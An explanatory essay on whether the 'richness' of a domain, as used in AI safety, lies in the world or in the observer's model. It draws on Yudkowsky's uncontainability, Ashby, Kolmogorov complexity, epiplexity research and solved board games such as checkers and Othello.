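# Is the richness of a domain a fact about the world or about the observer's model?

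## What makes a domain rich or narrow, and for whom

In AI safety, a domain is the part of the world, or the formal system, in which an agent acts, together with the actions open to it. A tic-tac-toe board with its rules and a company's computer network are both domains. Researchers call a domain rich when a capable agent has more ways to succeed than an observer can list or rule out, and narrow when the observer can list those ways or set a limit on them. The observer is whoever tries to foresee what can happen, such as a developer or a regulator. The agent is one kind of optimizer, which is any process that searches for strategies that reach a goal. Other optimizers include human burglars and evolutionary algorithms, programs that improve a design by varying it at random and keeping the variants that do better.

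The distinction between rich and narrow domains matters most before a system goes into use. In a narrow domain, someone can list the threats, guard against each one and sign a "narrowness certificate", a statement that the list is complete or that a known limit covers whatever it leaves out. In a rich domain, the same statement is a guess. It is less clear what makes a certificate true. If richness is a fact about the domain, a correct certificate is correct for everyone until the domain changes. If richness is a gap between the domain and the observer's model of it (the observer's account of how the domain works), a stronger attacker could make the certificate false even if the domain didn't change.

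### Yudkowsky's two criteria

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky defined rich domains on Arbital, an online reference site that covered AI alignment. By his definition, a domain is rich, "relative to our own intelligence", to the extent that its search space is too large and irregular for us to find all of the best strategies, and its known mechanics do not let us easily place absolute bounds on what can happen in it or on which goals someone could reach by strategy. An absolute bound is a limit that holds for every optimizer, however capable, if its premises are true.

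The search criterion requires a domain's search space to be both large and irregular. A sorted dictionary of a billion words is large, but a reader can use its order to find a word. Chess, which AISafety.info's *What is Vinge's principle?* uses to illustrate the criterion, is large and has no such order. Tic-tac-toe is neither large nor irregular. Every position has a best move, or several equally good ones, so there is a limit to how well anyone can play. A superintelligent computer could not beat a competent adult who moves first, because there is no undiscovered winning strategy.

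The criterion about bounds is separate, because an observer can sometimes rule out an outcome without listing any strategies. In *Constructor Theory*, the physicist David Deutsch (2012) compares the objection that a perpetual motion machine would violate a conservation law with the objection that a certain axle exerts too small a torque on the wheel. Both may be true, but an inventor who understood only the objection about the axle might waste a long time modifying the machine. The conservation law excludes every machine of the kind, including those nobody has imagined, much as chemistry excludes turning lead into gold with ordinary reagents. Geopolitics, the example AISafety.info gives for this criterion, has no comparable law.

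Yudkowsky joined the criteria with "and", while AISafety.info joins them with "or". With "or", machine design would count as rich even for someone worried only about perpetual motion, because nobody can search all possible machines. With "and", the conservation law makes it narrow for that purpose. The stricter reading suits safety work better because an observer who has either a sound bound or a complete list doesn't need the other. It also implies that a domain can be narrow with respect to one outcome and rich with respect to another.

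Both criteria refer to an observer. Under the first, the search space is too large for *our* intelligence. Under the second, the mechanics are the *known* ones and the bounds are those we can place *easily*, so a limit that exists but would take a century of mathematics to prove does not make the domain narrow today. On its face, then, the definition supports the view that richness is relative.

### Agents that an observer cannot contain

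Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, uses a companion term that describes the agent instead of the domain. An agent is cognitively uncontainable in a domain when we cannot hold all of its possible strategies in our minds. His example is a powerful chess program playing a novice. The program is uncontainable for the novice on the board, where he cannot imagine everything it might do, but easily containable in the wider world, where he knows it will not knock over the pieces or bribe the referee, as a human player could.

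An agent is usually uncontainable because it is smarter than the observer. Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would move could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making the predicted moves. A reader objects in a comment under Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* that a person could in principle predict each move by working through Deep Blue's calculations on paper. That is true, and it shows that the limit is partly a lack of time. But a person who had finished the calculation would no longer be the same observer as at the start of the example.

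Yudkowsky also allows for an AI that is less competent than a human overall but searches a part of the space that humans handle badly. Its strategies may surprise us even though ours are better on average, and he thinks most anecdotes about algorithms doing surprising things fit this description.

Strong uncontainability is worse because the agent uses facts that the observer lacks, so the observer would not recognise its strategy as effective even after seeing it. Yudkowsky imagines someone in the 11th century who wants to cool a house. That person would see the sense in running cool river water over nearby surfaces, but not in a sketch of an air conditioner, because the design relies on facts about pressure, temperature and electric power that nobody then knew. A chess novice who is shown a winning combination move by move, by contrast, can follow it to checkmate and agree that it works.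 More time to search would help the novice, but more time studying the sketch would not give the medieval householder a reason to build it.

### Three positions on where richness lies

One position is that richness is intrinsic to the domain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Properties* (2002) gives a test from the philosopher David Lewis, by which any perfect duplicate of a thing has the same intrinsic properties, whatever its surroundings. If richness is intrinsic, two identical computer networks are equally rich even if experts watch one and beginners watch the other.

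The best argument for this view is that every workable strategy was available before anyone found it. A software flaw exists before a burglar exploits it. An air conditioner would have cooled a house in the 11th century if somebody had built one and supplied it with power. Observers discover such options rather than create them, so a domain with many undiscovered options must have had them all along.

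Deutsch defends a similar idea for the whole of physics. He proposes that physics is basically about which transformations something can cause, which ones nothing can cause, and why. On his account, the answers do not depend on what causes the transformation. He counts a task as possible if the laws of nature set no limit, short of perfection, on how accurately something could perform it, regardless of what anyone knows.

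Another account of richness also nearly leaves the observer out. *Advanced agent properties*, on Arbital, calls a problem rich if more computing power keeps improving on the current best solution. A problem with a single inaccessible peak in a flat valley is not rich. Guessing a long random password is such a problem if a wrong guess gives no hint about the right one, because a brilliant guesser then does hardly better than a dull one. This account explains why some enormous search spaces give a clever agent nothing to exploit. But "current best" still means the best that somebody has found so far, and Arbital lists uncontainability itself among the properties whose thresholds depend on human ability.

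The argument from availability shows that the observer does not affect which strategies would work, unless the observer is part of the domain. But Yudkowsky did not define richness as the set of working strategies. A domain with three working strategies, all unknown to the people in charge, is more dangerous to them than a domain with three hundred that they have listed and blocked.

A second position therefore makes richness relative to the observer. Similar views have a long history in the study of complex systems. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby called a system "very large" when a particular observer with particular resources cannot handle it. *A Concept of Complexity for the Social Sciences* (1998) treats complexity as a property of the relationship between a system and its observer, rather than locating it in the system, which it describes as the more common practice. The mathematician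 John L. Casti, in *On System Complexity* (1985), compares complexity to a baseball pitch, which is neither a ball nor a strike until the umpire calls it. For him, a system is simple if there are only a few non-equivalent ways to interact with it. His ballpoint pen was simple to him because he could only write with it. A chemical engineer, who could also analyse the plastic, the ink and the design of the ball at the tip, would find the same pen far more complex.

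The machine learning paper *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) makes the idea more exact by defining a system as open-ended only from an observer's perspective. The system's products must be novel, meaning that some later product is always harder for the observer's current model to predict. They must also be learnable, meaning that a longer record of past products makes the next ones easier to predict. Whether a system that designs aircraft is open-ended therefore depends on who is observing it. A mouse may find the designs novel but cannot learn the principles behind them, which is roughly the medieval householder's position. A student of aerospace engineering finds them both novel and learnable. A superintelligent alien understands them all and finds none of them novel.

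Computing power alone can produce such a difference. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) shows this with pseudorandom generators, which are programs that stretch a short secret seed into a long string of digits. The string is simple to an observer with unlimited computing power, who can find the program and the seed. An observer who lacks the seed and has only realistic computing time cannot tell a strong generator's output from coin flips. The paper also uses Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules switch the cells of a grid on and off. An unlimited observer can just simulate the grid, but a limited one does better to learn what kinds of shapes emerge and how they move and collide. This is more than the rules themselves contain, so an observer can evidently know every rule of a domain without knowing what can happen in it.

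Still, some of these writers accept more of the intrinsic view than their slogans suggest. Casti writes that the three-body problem, which concerns the motion of three masses under gravity, is intrinsically more complex than any sequence of two-body problems. Finzi and colleagues accept that the string 1001011100 is, in an objective sense, more random than 0101010101. The length of the shortest program that prints a given string differs between programming languages by at most a fixed constant, and it does not depend on the observer's skill.

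A purely observer-relative view also has trouble with learning. Suppose a security team discovers a flaw in its network and adds it to a list. On this view, the network has become narrower, even though nothing in it has changed and an attacker can use the flaw as easily as before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the similar example of Xanthippe, who became a widow when Socrates died, though his death did not in itself change her. The philosopher P. T. Geach called this a "mere Cambridge" change. The team's discovery is a change of this kind, and the network really changes only when someone repairs the flaw. Discovery is valuable because it makes repair possible, but if a network is certified on the basis of discovery alone, an attacker still has the same options.

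The third position treats richness as a relation between the world, the optimizer and the observer. It includes the optimizer because an option is always an option for somebody. The psychologist James J. Gibson used the word "affordance" for what an environment offers an animal, for good or ill. For example, a gap in a wall affords passage only to a person small enough to fit through. *Towards a logic of affordances* (Gruszczyński, Menchón and colleagues, 2025) formalizes affordance as a relation between an actor, an object and an environment. Dunking a basketball, for instance, requires a tall and agile player, a ball of suitable size and a court with a hoop. To describe richness, this relation needs an added place for the observer, and the object and the environment can be combined as "the world".

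Gruszczyński and colleagues supply a good tool for describing what an observer knows, called a rough set. An observer who knows things only by a list of attributes cannot tell apart two things that match on all of them. They describe six television sets by price, guarantee, sound and screen, and two of the six match on all four. If a collection contains only one of the matching pair, the observer can say only that each is *possibly* a member. The same applies to strategies. The medieval householder cannot tell the sketch of a working air conditioner from the sketch of a useless box. Learning one more relevant attribute would let the householder distinguish them, but it would not change which strategies work.

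The relational view also explains why knowing more made the object more complex in Casti's pen example, when one would expect study to make a domain narrower. The chemical engineer is both an optimizer with more options than the writer and an observer with a longer list of those options. Whether the domain becomes richer or narrower depends on who is acting and who is watching. A similar division appears when Hughes and colleagues explain why AdA, an agent trained in a simulated world with 25 billion possible task variants, stops producing novelty after about a month. They blame limits in both the richness of the task space and the size of the agent's neural network.

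### Fifty strategies, two optimizers and a barrier

An example with invented numbers shows how the three parts of the relation can change independently. Suppose that 50 strategies would work in some domain and that the observer has listed 12 of them. If *F* is the set of working strategies that the optimizer can find and *L* is the observer's list, the unforeseen options are the strategies in *F* but not in *L*.

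| | Would work | Optimizer finds | Of these, on the list | Unforeseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak optimizer, original list | 50 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Stronger optimizer, original list | 50 | 30 | 12 | 18 |
| Stronger optimizer, list after study | 50 | 30 | 28 | 2 |

An observer who tested the domain with the weak optimizer would find one surprise and might well call the domain narrow. With the stronger optimizer there are 18 surprises, although neither the domain nor the list has changed. Study then reduces the number to 2 by changing only the list. The world's total is 50 in all three cases.

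The 2 in the last row applies to only one optimizer. If the observer's study added only strategies from among that optimizer's 30, the list now holds 28, and an optimizer able to find all fifty would have 22 unforeseen options. The number of unforeseen options also doesn't depend only on ability. An optimizer that found just 8 strategies, none of them among the observer's original 12, would have 8 unforeseen options, more than the weak optimizer had with its 10. This matches Yudkowsky's example of an AI that is less competent but searches differently.

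The fixed total is the part of the example most open to challenge. *Beyond Reductionism Twice* (2013) argues that no procedure could list all the uses of a screwdriver, because their number is indefinite and they have no natural order. The inference is hasty, but the difficulty is real. Counting raises a related difficulty. The abstract of *Apparent Computational Complexity in Physical Systems* notes that observing a system more or less finely can change the number of states it appears to have. Similarly, a locksmith may count two ways of picking a lock as one strategy, while an insurer counts them as two. The intrinsic view can survive these difficulties, since it needs only a fact about whether each given strategy would work, but it should give up the idea that the world determines how many strategies there are.

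Suppose a physical barrier, such as a cut cable, leaves only 5 of the 50 strategies working. The weak optimizer drops from 10 working strategies to at most 5, the stronger one from 30 to at most 5, and one that overlooks nothing from 50 to 5. Even an observer who has listed no strategies now faces at most 5 unforeseen ones, whoever the opponent is. The barrier helps against every optimizer, whereas study helped only against those whose strategies the observer had managed to list. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) make the general point about a superintelligence bound by physical law: whatever limits it would also limit anything less intelligent.

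This holds only if the barrier really blocks the 45 strategies and does not open new ones. A guard at the door, for example, stops many intruders but can be bribed. The barrier would protect just as well if nobody had counted the 5 strategies that remain. Claiming beforehand that only 5 remain is harder, because the observer has to get that number from a model of the barrier, and the model may leave something out.

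## How complex a brain is to a neurophysiologist and to a butcher

Ashby (1956) was an early defender of the view that a system is complex only relative to an observer. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, a book on the study of control and communication in animals and machines, he measured a system's size by the number of distinctions an observer makes. He rejected mass as a measure because the sun and the earth together are a small system for an astronomer, who can describe their motion with twelve numbers. The number of parts doesn't work either, because a family is five people or an astronomical number of atoms, depending on who is counting. He called a system "very large" if "its richness and complexity" prevent a given observer from fully observing, controlling or predicting it.

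Ashby's classic case is a nineteenth-century physicist who tries to predict a gas by applying Newton's mechanics to every particle. Nobody could record so many particles, let alone calculate their future. Yet the physicist could predict the pressure quite well because, as Ashby points out, almost all samples of a gas such as oxygen behave alike. An observer can describe a very large system statistically, with a few rules that each cover many parts. By the two criteria of richness, the gas has too many states to search, but an observer can still put bounds on its pressure.

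Ashby also mentions an exception. The physicist Lord Rayleigh and the chemist William Ramsay kept getting a different atomic weight from some specimens of nitrogen than from others. The cause was argon, then an unknown gas, in the nitrogen they had taken from the air. The error was in believing that the flask held only nitrogen, not in the statistical rule for nitrogen.

In 1956 Ashby still wrote of problems that defeat us by their "intrinsic complexity". By 1973 he had given up on measuring any such thing and concluded that complexity is in the eye of the beholder. He proposed to measure a system's complexity by the amount of information someone needs to describe it, and he compared two people looking at a brain. A neurophysiologist sees a mass of fibres and enzymes and would take a very long time to pass on a detailed description. A butcher only has to tell the brain from about thirty other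 meats. One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and five questions can separate 2⁵ = 32 items, so the butcher needs just under five bits (log₂ 30, or about 4.9).

Unlike the physicist, who would like to predict every particle but can't, the butcher has no use for a longer description. An observer's model can be short because he can't make it longer or because he doesn't want to, and what he wants can change. In another of Ashby's examples, a bicycle is simple until it is the only clue to a crime, when any scratch might matter.

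The butcher's description of a brain changed in a similar way after the appearance of BSE, a fatal brain disease of cattle. In 1989 the British government banned cattle brains from human food as a precaution. Whether a brain carries the disease, which could kill a customer who ate it, is one more yes-or-no question, so the butcher's description grows from five bits to six. A butcher could not answer that question by looking at the brain, and he had no reason to ask it before the disease appeared.

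The economist Herbert Simon argued in 1962 that complexity also depends on how we choose to describe a structure. We can describe a circle with a very long list of points or with a single instruction to someone holding a compass. Simon thought that most complex structures in the world are highly repetitive, so they become simple once someone finds the right description. This suggests that we could remove the observer by measuring the length of the shortest possible description rather than any one person's.

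### The shortest possible description

In the 1960s the mathematicians Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin each turned this idea into a definition. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of digits *x* is the length of the shortest program that prints *x* and then stops:

*K*(*x*) = min { |*p*| : *U*(*p*) = *x* }

Here *U* is a universal computer, meaning one that can imitate any other, *p* is a program for it, and |*p*| is the program's length in bits. A very short program can output a million digits that alternate between 0 and 1. A sequence of a million coin flips almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself, because there are far fewer short programs than possible sequences. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program ten or more bits shorter than the string.

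The choice of computer affects the answer, but the invariance theorem limits the effect. For any two universal computers *U* and *V* there is a constant *C* such that

|*K*_U(*x*) − *K*_V(*x*)| ≤ *C* for every string *x*.

A programmer can run a program for *U* on *V* by putting in front of it an interpreter, a program that makes *V* behave like *U*. The interpreter has a fixed length, so it adds the same number of bits to every program.

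An interpreter of a few thousand bits makes little difference to the complexity of a billion-digit string, but it can determine which of two short strings counts as simpler. Someone could build a computer on which a one-bit program prints 1001011100, and on that computer the string would be simpler than 0101010101. Finzi and colleagues are in effect assuming an ordinary computer when they call the irregular string objectively more random. The theorem is even less useful for the butcher's description, which is only five bits long.

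Another difficulty is that no program can calculate *K* for every string. To be sure a program is the shortest, one would have to rule out all shorter ones, and there is no general way to tell which of those will eventually stop. Chaitin proved the stronger result that any formal system of proof has a limit *L* such that the system cannot prove of any particular string that its complexity exceeds *L*, even though nearly all strings are more complex than that. Finzi and colleagues note that *L* is often no more than a few thousand bits.

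An observer can therefore prove that a string is simple by producing a short program that generates it, but cannot prove that a long string is as complex as it looks. Certifying a domain is similar. Producing a strategy shows that one exists, but failing to find another does not show that there are no more. A bound such as the conservation of energy can sometimes rule out others.

*K* also doesn't depend on how long a program takes to run. The shortest program counts even if it would run for longer than the age of the universe, so the definition assumes an observer with unlimited computing power and leaves out the differences between real ones.

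The physicist James Crutchfield, working with Karl Young and later with Cosma Shalizi, tried a different way to measure complexity intrinsically. Coin flips have nearly the highest possible Kolmogorov complexity, but most people would say they have no structure. Crutchfield and his co-authors instead asked how much of a process's past one has to remember to predict its future as well as possible. They grouped all the pasts that lead to the same forecast and called each group a causal state. The statistical complexity of the process is the entropy of these states, which is the average number of bits needed to record which state the process is in.

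A fair coin has a single causal state, because past flips don't change the forecast, so its statistical complexity is zero. A sequence that alternates between 0 and 1 has two equally common states, so its complexity is one bit. If a 0 always follows a 1, but a fair coin decides what follows a 0, the process spends two thirds of its time in the state "the last digit was 0" and one third in the other. Its complexity is the entropy of that distribution, about 0.92 bits.

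Shalizi and Crutchfield proved in 2001 that, among the sets of states that best predict a process, one requires the least memory, and that this set is essentially unique. They therefore have a good claim to have found structure that belongs to the process, since any two observers seeking the best prediction with the least memory would arrive at the same states. But the observers must still choose what to record. A neurophysiologist who records voltages and a butcher who records kinds of meat start from different processes, and the theorem applies to each separately.

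Finzi and colleagues object that statistical complexity, too, ignores limits on computing. Suppose a pseudorandom generator has 256 bits of internal memory, and every setting of the memory is equally likely and leads to a different output. An observer with unlimited computing power who has seen enough of the output can work out the setting and predict everything that follows, so the statistical complexity is 256 bits. To an observer with realistic computing power, the output looks like coin flips, which have one causal state and a statistical complexity of zero.

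### Structure for an observer with limited computing power

Finzi and colleagues show that restricting Kolmogorov's definition to programs that run quickly does not repair it for the generator. The program consisting of the generator and its seed is both short and fast. A limited observer could run it easily but has no practical way to find it.

Their own measure, epiplexity (short for "epistemic complexity"), starts from the idea of describing data in two parts. The first part is a model, and the second records whatever the model failed to predict. If a model gives an outcome the probability *p*, recording that outcome takes log₂(1/*p*) bits, so an outcome with a probability of one in eight takes three. Now fix a limit *T* on running time, and consider every program that can, within that limit, assign probabilities to all the possible versions of a dataset *X*. For each program, add its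 length to the average number of bits it needs for recording the data. The program with the smallest total is *P*\*, and it defines two quantities:

*S*_T(*X*) = |*P*\*| and *H*_T(*X*) = E[log₂ 1/*P*\*(*X*)]

*S* is the epiplexity, which is the length of the best model. *H* is the time-bounded entropy, which is the average number of bits that remain unpredictable even with that model. E is the average over the versions of the data.

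Suppose somebody tosses a coin 1,000 times, with a 90% chance of heads on each toss. A program that treats heads and tails as equally likely needs 1,000 bits to record the tosses. A program that also states the bias might be 20 bits longer, but it needs only about 469 bits for the tosses, so its total is smaller. The extra 20 bits count as structure and the 469 as randomness. With a fair coin, no extra line in the program would save more bits than it added, and almost all of the information would be random.

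The same definition applies to a pseudorandom generator. It averages over every seed the generator might have used, so a program that contains one particular seed would predict one string well and all the others badly. Suppose a strong generator stretches a 256-bit seed into a million bits. An observer with unlimited computing time finds 256 bits of entropy in the output. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for observers with realistic computing times, the entropy is nearly a million bits and the epiplexity is little more than a constant. The proof assumes that strong generators exist, as most cryptographers believe.

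The limited observer therefore sees far more randomness than the unlimited one, but no more structure to learn. An attacker faces the same obstacle, so a good generator is useful for making passwords.

Finzi and colleagues tested the measure on elementary cellular automata. Each is a row of cells that are on or off, and a cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations, so eight bits specify a rule, and there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. The researchers ran a rule for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells and trained neural networks to predict the final row from the starting one. They estimated the information in 100 million units of such data.

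| Rule | What happened in training | Structure (epiplexity) | Randomness (time-bounded entropy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The networks soon predicted the result as well as possible | Low | Low |
| 30 | The networks made no progress | Low | High |
| 54 | The networks kept improving slowly | High | Medium |

The three rules are equally short and take the same number of steps to run, so an observer who judged the systems by either measure would have no reason to expect such different results.

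In another experiment, the networks had to predict four steps of rule 30 on a row of 32 cells while up to five of the starting cells were hidden. With *h* cells hidden, there are 2^*h* possible starting rows, so five hidden cells leave 32 candidates. The computation needed for the best possible prediction grew exponentially with *h*, as if the networks were checking every candidate and discarding those that did not fit. The rule that produced the data involves no such elimination. The networks had to learn it because some of the starting cells were hidden. A security team that knows how a system works but not its exact state has the same kind of extra work.

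More computing power usually reveals more structure. Using published figures on how language models improve with scale, Finzi and colleagues derive that epiplexity, their measure of this structure, grows roughly as *T* to the power 0.19 while computing power, *T*, is scarce. Ten times the computing power would then reveal about 55% more structure. This fits Casti's example of the pen, which was more complex for the chemical engineer than for the writer.

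But the trend can reverse, because an observer with enough computing power to run the rules of the Game of Life no longer needs to learn about its shapes. Finzi and colleagues base a definition of emergence on this. A system meets it if a weaker and a stronger observer find about the same structure in a single step, but over many steps the weaker one needs a longer model, by a margin that grows without limit as the grid grows. They have not proved that the Game of Life meets the definition.

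The effect did appear with rule 54, run for 64 steps. Some networks had to predict the final row directly, while others could write out the row at 16 stages along the way. With little computing, the direct networks did better, and they learned more structure as computing increased. Above a threshold, the 16-stage networks took the lead and the measured epiplexity dropped abruptly, probably because they had learned simply to apply the rule. Allowing two, four or eight stages brought no advantage. An observer halfway to that threshold would have found the system more complex the more computing they used, with no sign that a simple account was within reach.

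The numbers need some caution. Nobody can search all programs, so the researchers use neural networks instead. One of their two methods adds up how far the network's prediction error is above its final level during training. The other counts the bits needed for one network to learn from another. The first typically gives a figure several times larger, although the two mostly rank datasets in the same order. The theory is little help in checking the estimates. A theorem shows that some data have epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their length, but a logarithm grows very slowly, and the proof gives no example of such data.

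### Agents smaller than their world

All these measures assume an observer who looks at data from outside, but a person who tries to foresee what can happen in the world is also part of it. *Embedded World-Models* (2018), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains why this makes exact modeling difficult. An agent larger than its environment could hold an exact model of it and think through every course of action. An agent inside its environment would also have to model itself in every detail, and that model would need to be as big as the whole agent.

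In 2024, the machine learning researchers Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton named a related idea the "big world hypothesis". They proposed that in many learning problems, the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent. The agent cannot fully perceive the world or store the best action for every situation, so it has to use approximations. The opposing view is that many real problems have simple solutions, which a large enough agent can find and then rely on indefinitely.

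Each view is right about some problems. Tic-tac-toe has a simple solution however big the world around it is. But a simple solution helps an agent more than an observer, because the agent needs only one strategy that works, while the observer has to anticipate all of them. If a simple trick opens a lock, the burglar needs only that trick, but the owner, who doesn't know which one it is, may have to guard against many.

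Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues make the hypothesis measurable in *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024). They define an agent's capacity *c* as how much information about the past it can retain, and they call an environment *k*-complex if the smallest error achievable with capacity *c* shrinks in proportion to 1/*c*^*k*. Cutting that error to a tenth takes ten times the capacity when *k* is 1 and a hundred times when *k* is ½. In many standard tests, by contrast, extra capacity soon stops reducing the error much.

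They also define what it means for an environment to keep changing *with respect to an agent*. An agent with a perfect memory might eventually have nothing left to learn, while an agent with a small memory in the same environment keeps encountering useful facts that it has forgotten or never had room for. This second definition is about one agent, but *k* describes how error falls across all capacities, so it is a property of the environment.

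Epiplexity can be read in the same way. It has one value for each computing limit, and the whole series of values is a fact about the data once someone has fixed a reference computer. Two butchers with the same list of meats will both arrive at five bits, and the neurophysiologist will agree with them if somebody shows him the list. Relative complexity is therefore less a matter of taste than Ashby's phrase "eye of the beholder" suggests.

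Researchers usually model a small agent in a big world by imposing a limit on it, such as a maximum memory. In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) instead derive the limit from the agent being inside its environment. Their environment is an infinite system that can carry out any computation and in which each part responds only to its surroundings. One example is the Game of Life on an infinite grid, where an agent is a finite patch of the grid. They prove that no agent, whatever its size, can produce every pattern of behaviour.

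Part of the proof can be illustrated with an agent whose memory consists of ten cells, which gives it 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible internal states. If its input stays the same, it must return to an earlier state within 1,024 steps, and from then on it repeats itself. It therefore cannot produce a pattern that takes longer than that to repeat. Adding cells raises this limit but does not remove it. Lewandowski and colleagues add that such an agent perceives the world coarsely and slowly, because it cannot be arbitrarily small and several steps of the environment may pass during one of its own.

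This result holds for both attackers and observers. It compares each of them with the whole world, but richness depends on how attackers and observers compare with each other in one domain. A big world can also contain domains that aren't rich. If somebody sealed off a patch of ten cells, an observer outside could list all 1,024 of its states.

The sealing matters because in the Game of Life influence spreads by one cell in every direction at each step. A cell's state depends on 9 cells one step earlier, 25 cells two steps earlier, 441 cells ten steps earlier and 40,401 cells a hundred steps earlier. To guarantee a prediction about a small patch, an observer must therefore know far more of the grid for a hundred steps ahead than for one, even though the patch and the rules are the same. Unless something seals the domain, its size depends on how far ahead the observer's predictions have to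 hold.

### From information to strategies

Epiplexity measures what an observer can learn by predicting data, while richness concerns what an optimizer can achieve by acting. The two are connected because a clever optimizer needs some structure to exploit, and a long random password offers none. Finzi and colleagues found a milder case when they compared text, chess games and a collection of small images. The images contained the most information in total but the least structure, because more than 99% of their information was random detail such as the exact brightness of each pixel. A measure that counted all information equally would rank the images as the most complex of the three.

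Even so, the amount of structure is a poor guide to the number of strategies. Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity does not measure whether the structure is relevant to any particular task. A detailed history of the weather may have a great deal of structure and still be useless to a burglar, who can get into the house if he knows one short fact, such as where the owner keeps the spare key.

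An invented example shows a deeper mismatch. Suppose a company records a million sessions on its network, and an intruder uses an unknown flaw in one of them. A model that includes the flaw might give such a session a probability of one in a million, so recording it would take about 20 bits. A model that omits the flaw might give it one in a trillion, so recording it would take about 40 bits. Including the flaw therefore shortens the whole record by about 20 bits. Describing the flaw almost certainly takes more than that, in which case the shortest two-part description leaves it out. The model that omits the flaw is then better by the standard of epiplexity.

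The model is better only while intruders stay rare. An optimizer that finds the flaw can use it in every session, and the company can then learn very little about the new sessions from the old record. A measure based on data depends on how often things happen, and the optimizer chooses what happens next. For the same reason, a network trained on ordinary traffic may predict that traffic almost perfectly and still be useless for working out what a determined attacker could do.

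Information can, however, limit the number of strategies. If an agent can act only by pressing a button ten times, choosing between two buttons each time, it has at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 courses of action, and an observer can try them all on a copy of the machine. With 300 presses the limit is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe and too many to list. Both limits hold however intelligent the agent is, provided it really can do nothing except press the buttons.

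## Board games whose rules are fully known

A board game, considered as a formal system, resembles the machine with two buttons. Its rules specify every available move and exactly what each one does. This leaves aside whatever a player might do with a physical board or the computer that runs the game. Someone who has read the rules knows everything about how the game works, so if richness came only from ignorance of a domain's mechanics, no formal game could be rich.

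Five familiar games differ enormously in size, and people have solved only the smaller ones.

| Game | Legal positions | Solved so far |
|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 5,478 | Every position; perfect play is a draw |
| Checkers | 5 × 10²⁰ | From the starting position, a draw |
| Othello | About 10²⁸ | From the starting position, a draw |
| Chess | About 5 × 10⁴⁴ | Only endings: all with up to seven pieces and 1.3% of those with eight |
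| Go | 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ | Only very small boards |

The computer scientist John Tromp estimated the chess figure by sampling positions and calculated the Go figure exactly. The Othello figure is a rough estimate.

### What it means to solve a game

*Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) distinguishes three levels of solution. A game is ultra-weakly solved if we know the result when both sides play perfectly, but not necessarily how to achieve it. It is weakly solved if we also have a strategy that achieves this result from the starting position. It is strongly solved if we know the result from every position that can arise.

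The board game Hex shows how little an ultra-weak solution can contain. Two players take turns placing stones, each trying to connect two opposite sides of the board. Suppose the second player had a winning strategy. The first player could place a stone anywhere and then follow that same strategy, since an extra stone never hurts in Hex. Both players would then win, which is impossible. Since Hex can't end in a draw, the first player must have a winning strategy. This argument rules out a winning strategy for the second player, much as a conservation law rules out perpetual motion, but it doesn't supply a single move of the first player's strategy, which is still unknown on large boards.

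A weak solution is more useful and still far smaller than the game. To guarantee a draw, a player needs only one good reply to each move the opponent might make. If every turn offers ten moves and a game lasts twenty turns, there are 10²⁰ possible games, but a strategy for one side has to cover only 10¹⁰ of them.

To solve checkers, Schaeffer and colleagues worked backwards from the end of the game, evaluating every position with one piece, then every position with two, and so on. Each position eventually leads to one with a known result or to a repetition, which is a draw. By 2005 they had the results of all 39 trillion positions with ten pieces or fewer. Other programs searched forward from the opening until they reached those positions, which took very roughly 10¹⁴ steps. They found that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, as the best players had believed for decades. The resulting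 program will at least draw against any opponent, provided that the computation contains no error that affects the result. To guard against such errors, the researchers repeated and cross-checked much of the computation.

*Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) weakly solves Othello, also as a draw. Takizawa chose 2,587 early positions whose predicted results would together imply the draw, then proved the predictions by solving about 1.5 billion later positions. His software examined 1.5 × 10¹⁸ positions, at most one in six billion of the game's total. Much of that work went into positions where one side already seemed clearly ahead. He concludes that a solver cannot skip such positions, because an estimate is not a proof. His program never loses, but it might fail to exploit an opponent's blunder. He considers a strong solution intractable.

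For chess, programmers have built endgame tables by working backwards from checkmate. The free tables are complete for positions with up to seven pieces, counting the kings. *Op1*, by the chess site Lichess, describes an addition limited to eight-piece positions in which a white pawn and a black pawn block each other's path to promotion. It covers 1.3% of all eight-piece positions but about half of the eight-piece endings that people reach in games. In *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*, a forum thread from May 2026, the programmer Ronald de Man presented software that can in principle produce the full eight-piece set on ordinary hardware. He had finished two of the 2,520 tables. He expects the whole set to fill 1,500 to 2,000 terabytes and sees storage as a bigger obstacle than calculation. Even the full set would cover fewer than one in 10²⁶ legal chess positions.

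Such methods are far from able to solve Go on the standard 19-by-19 board. A program solved the 5-by-5 board in 2002. For the 9-by-9 board, the Go program KataGo has compiled large books of openings by playing out and evaluating lines of play. The *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) reports that most lines thought to be draws have stayed draws since the 2024 version, but the evaluations of some other variations changed greatly. These changes show that the books contain estimates rather than proven results.

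### Whether a solved game is narrow for a person

The proof that solved checkers helps players less than the word "solved" suggests. The Checker Maven's *Checkers Has Been Solved* (2007) points out that a player can now draw every game with a very powerful computer, an enormous database and sophisticated code. The stored part of the proof alone contains about ten million positions, and software has to recompute the rest on request. Someone playing from memory still has to foresee an opponent's traps, as before.

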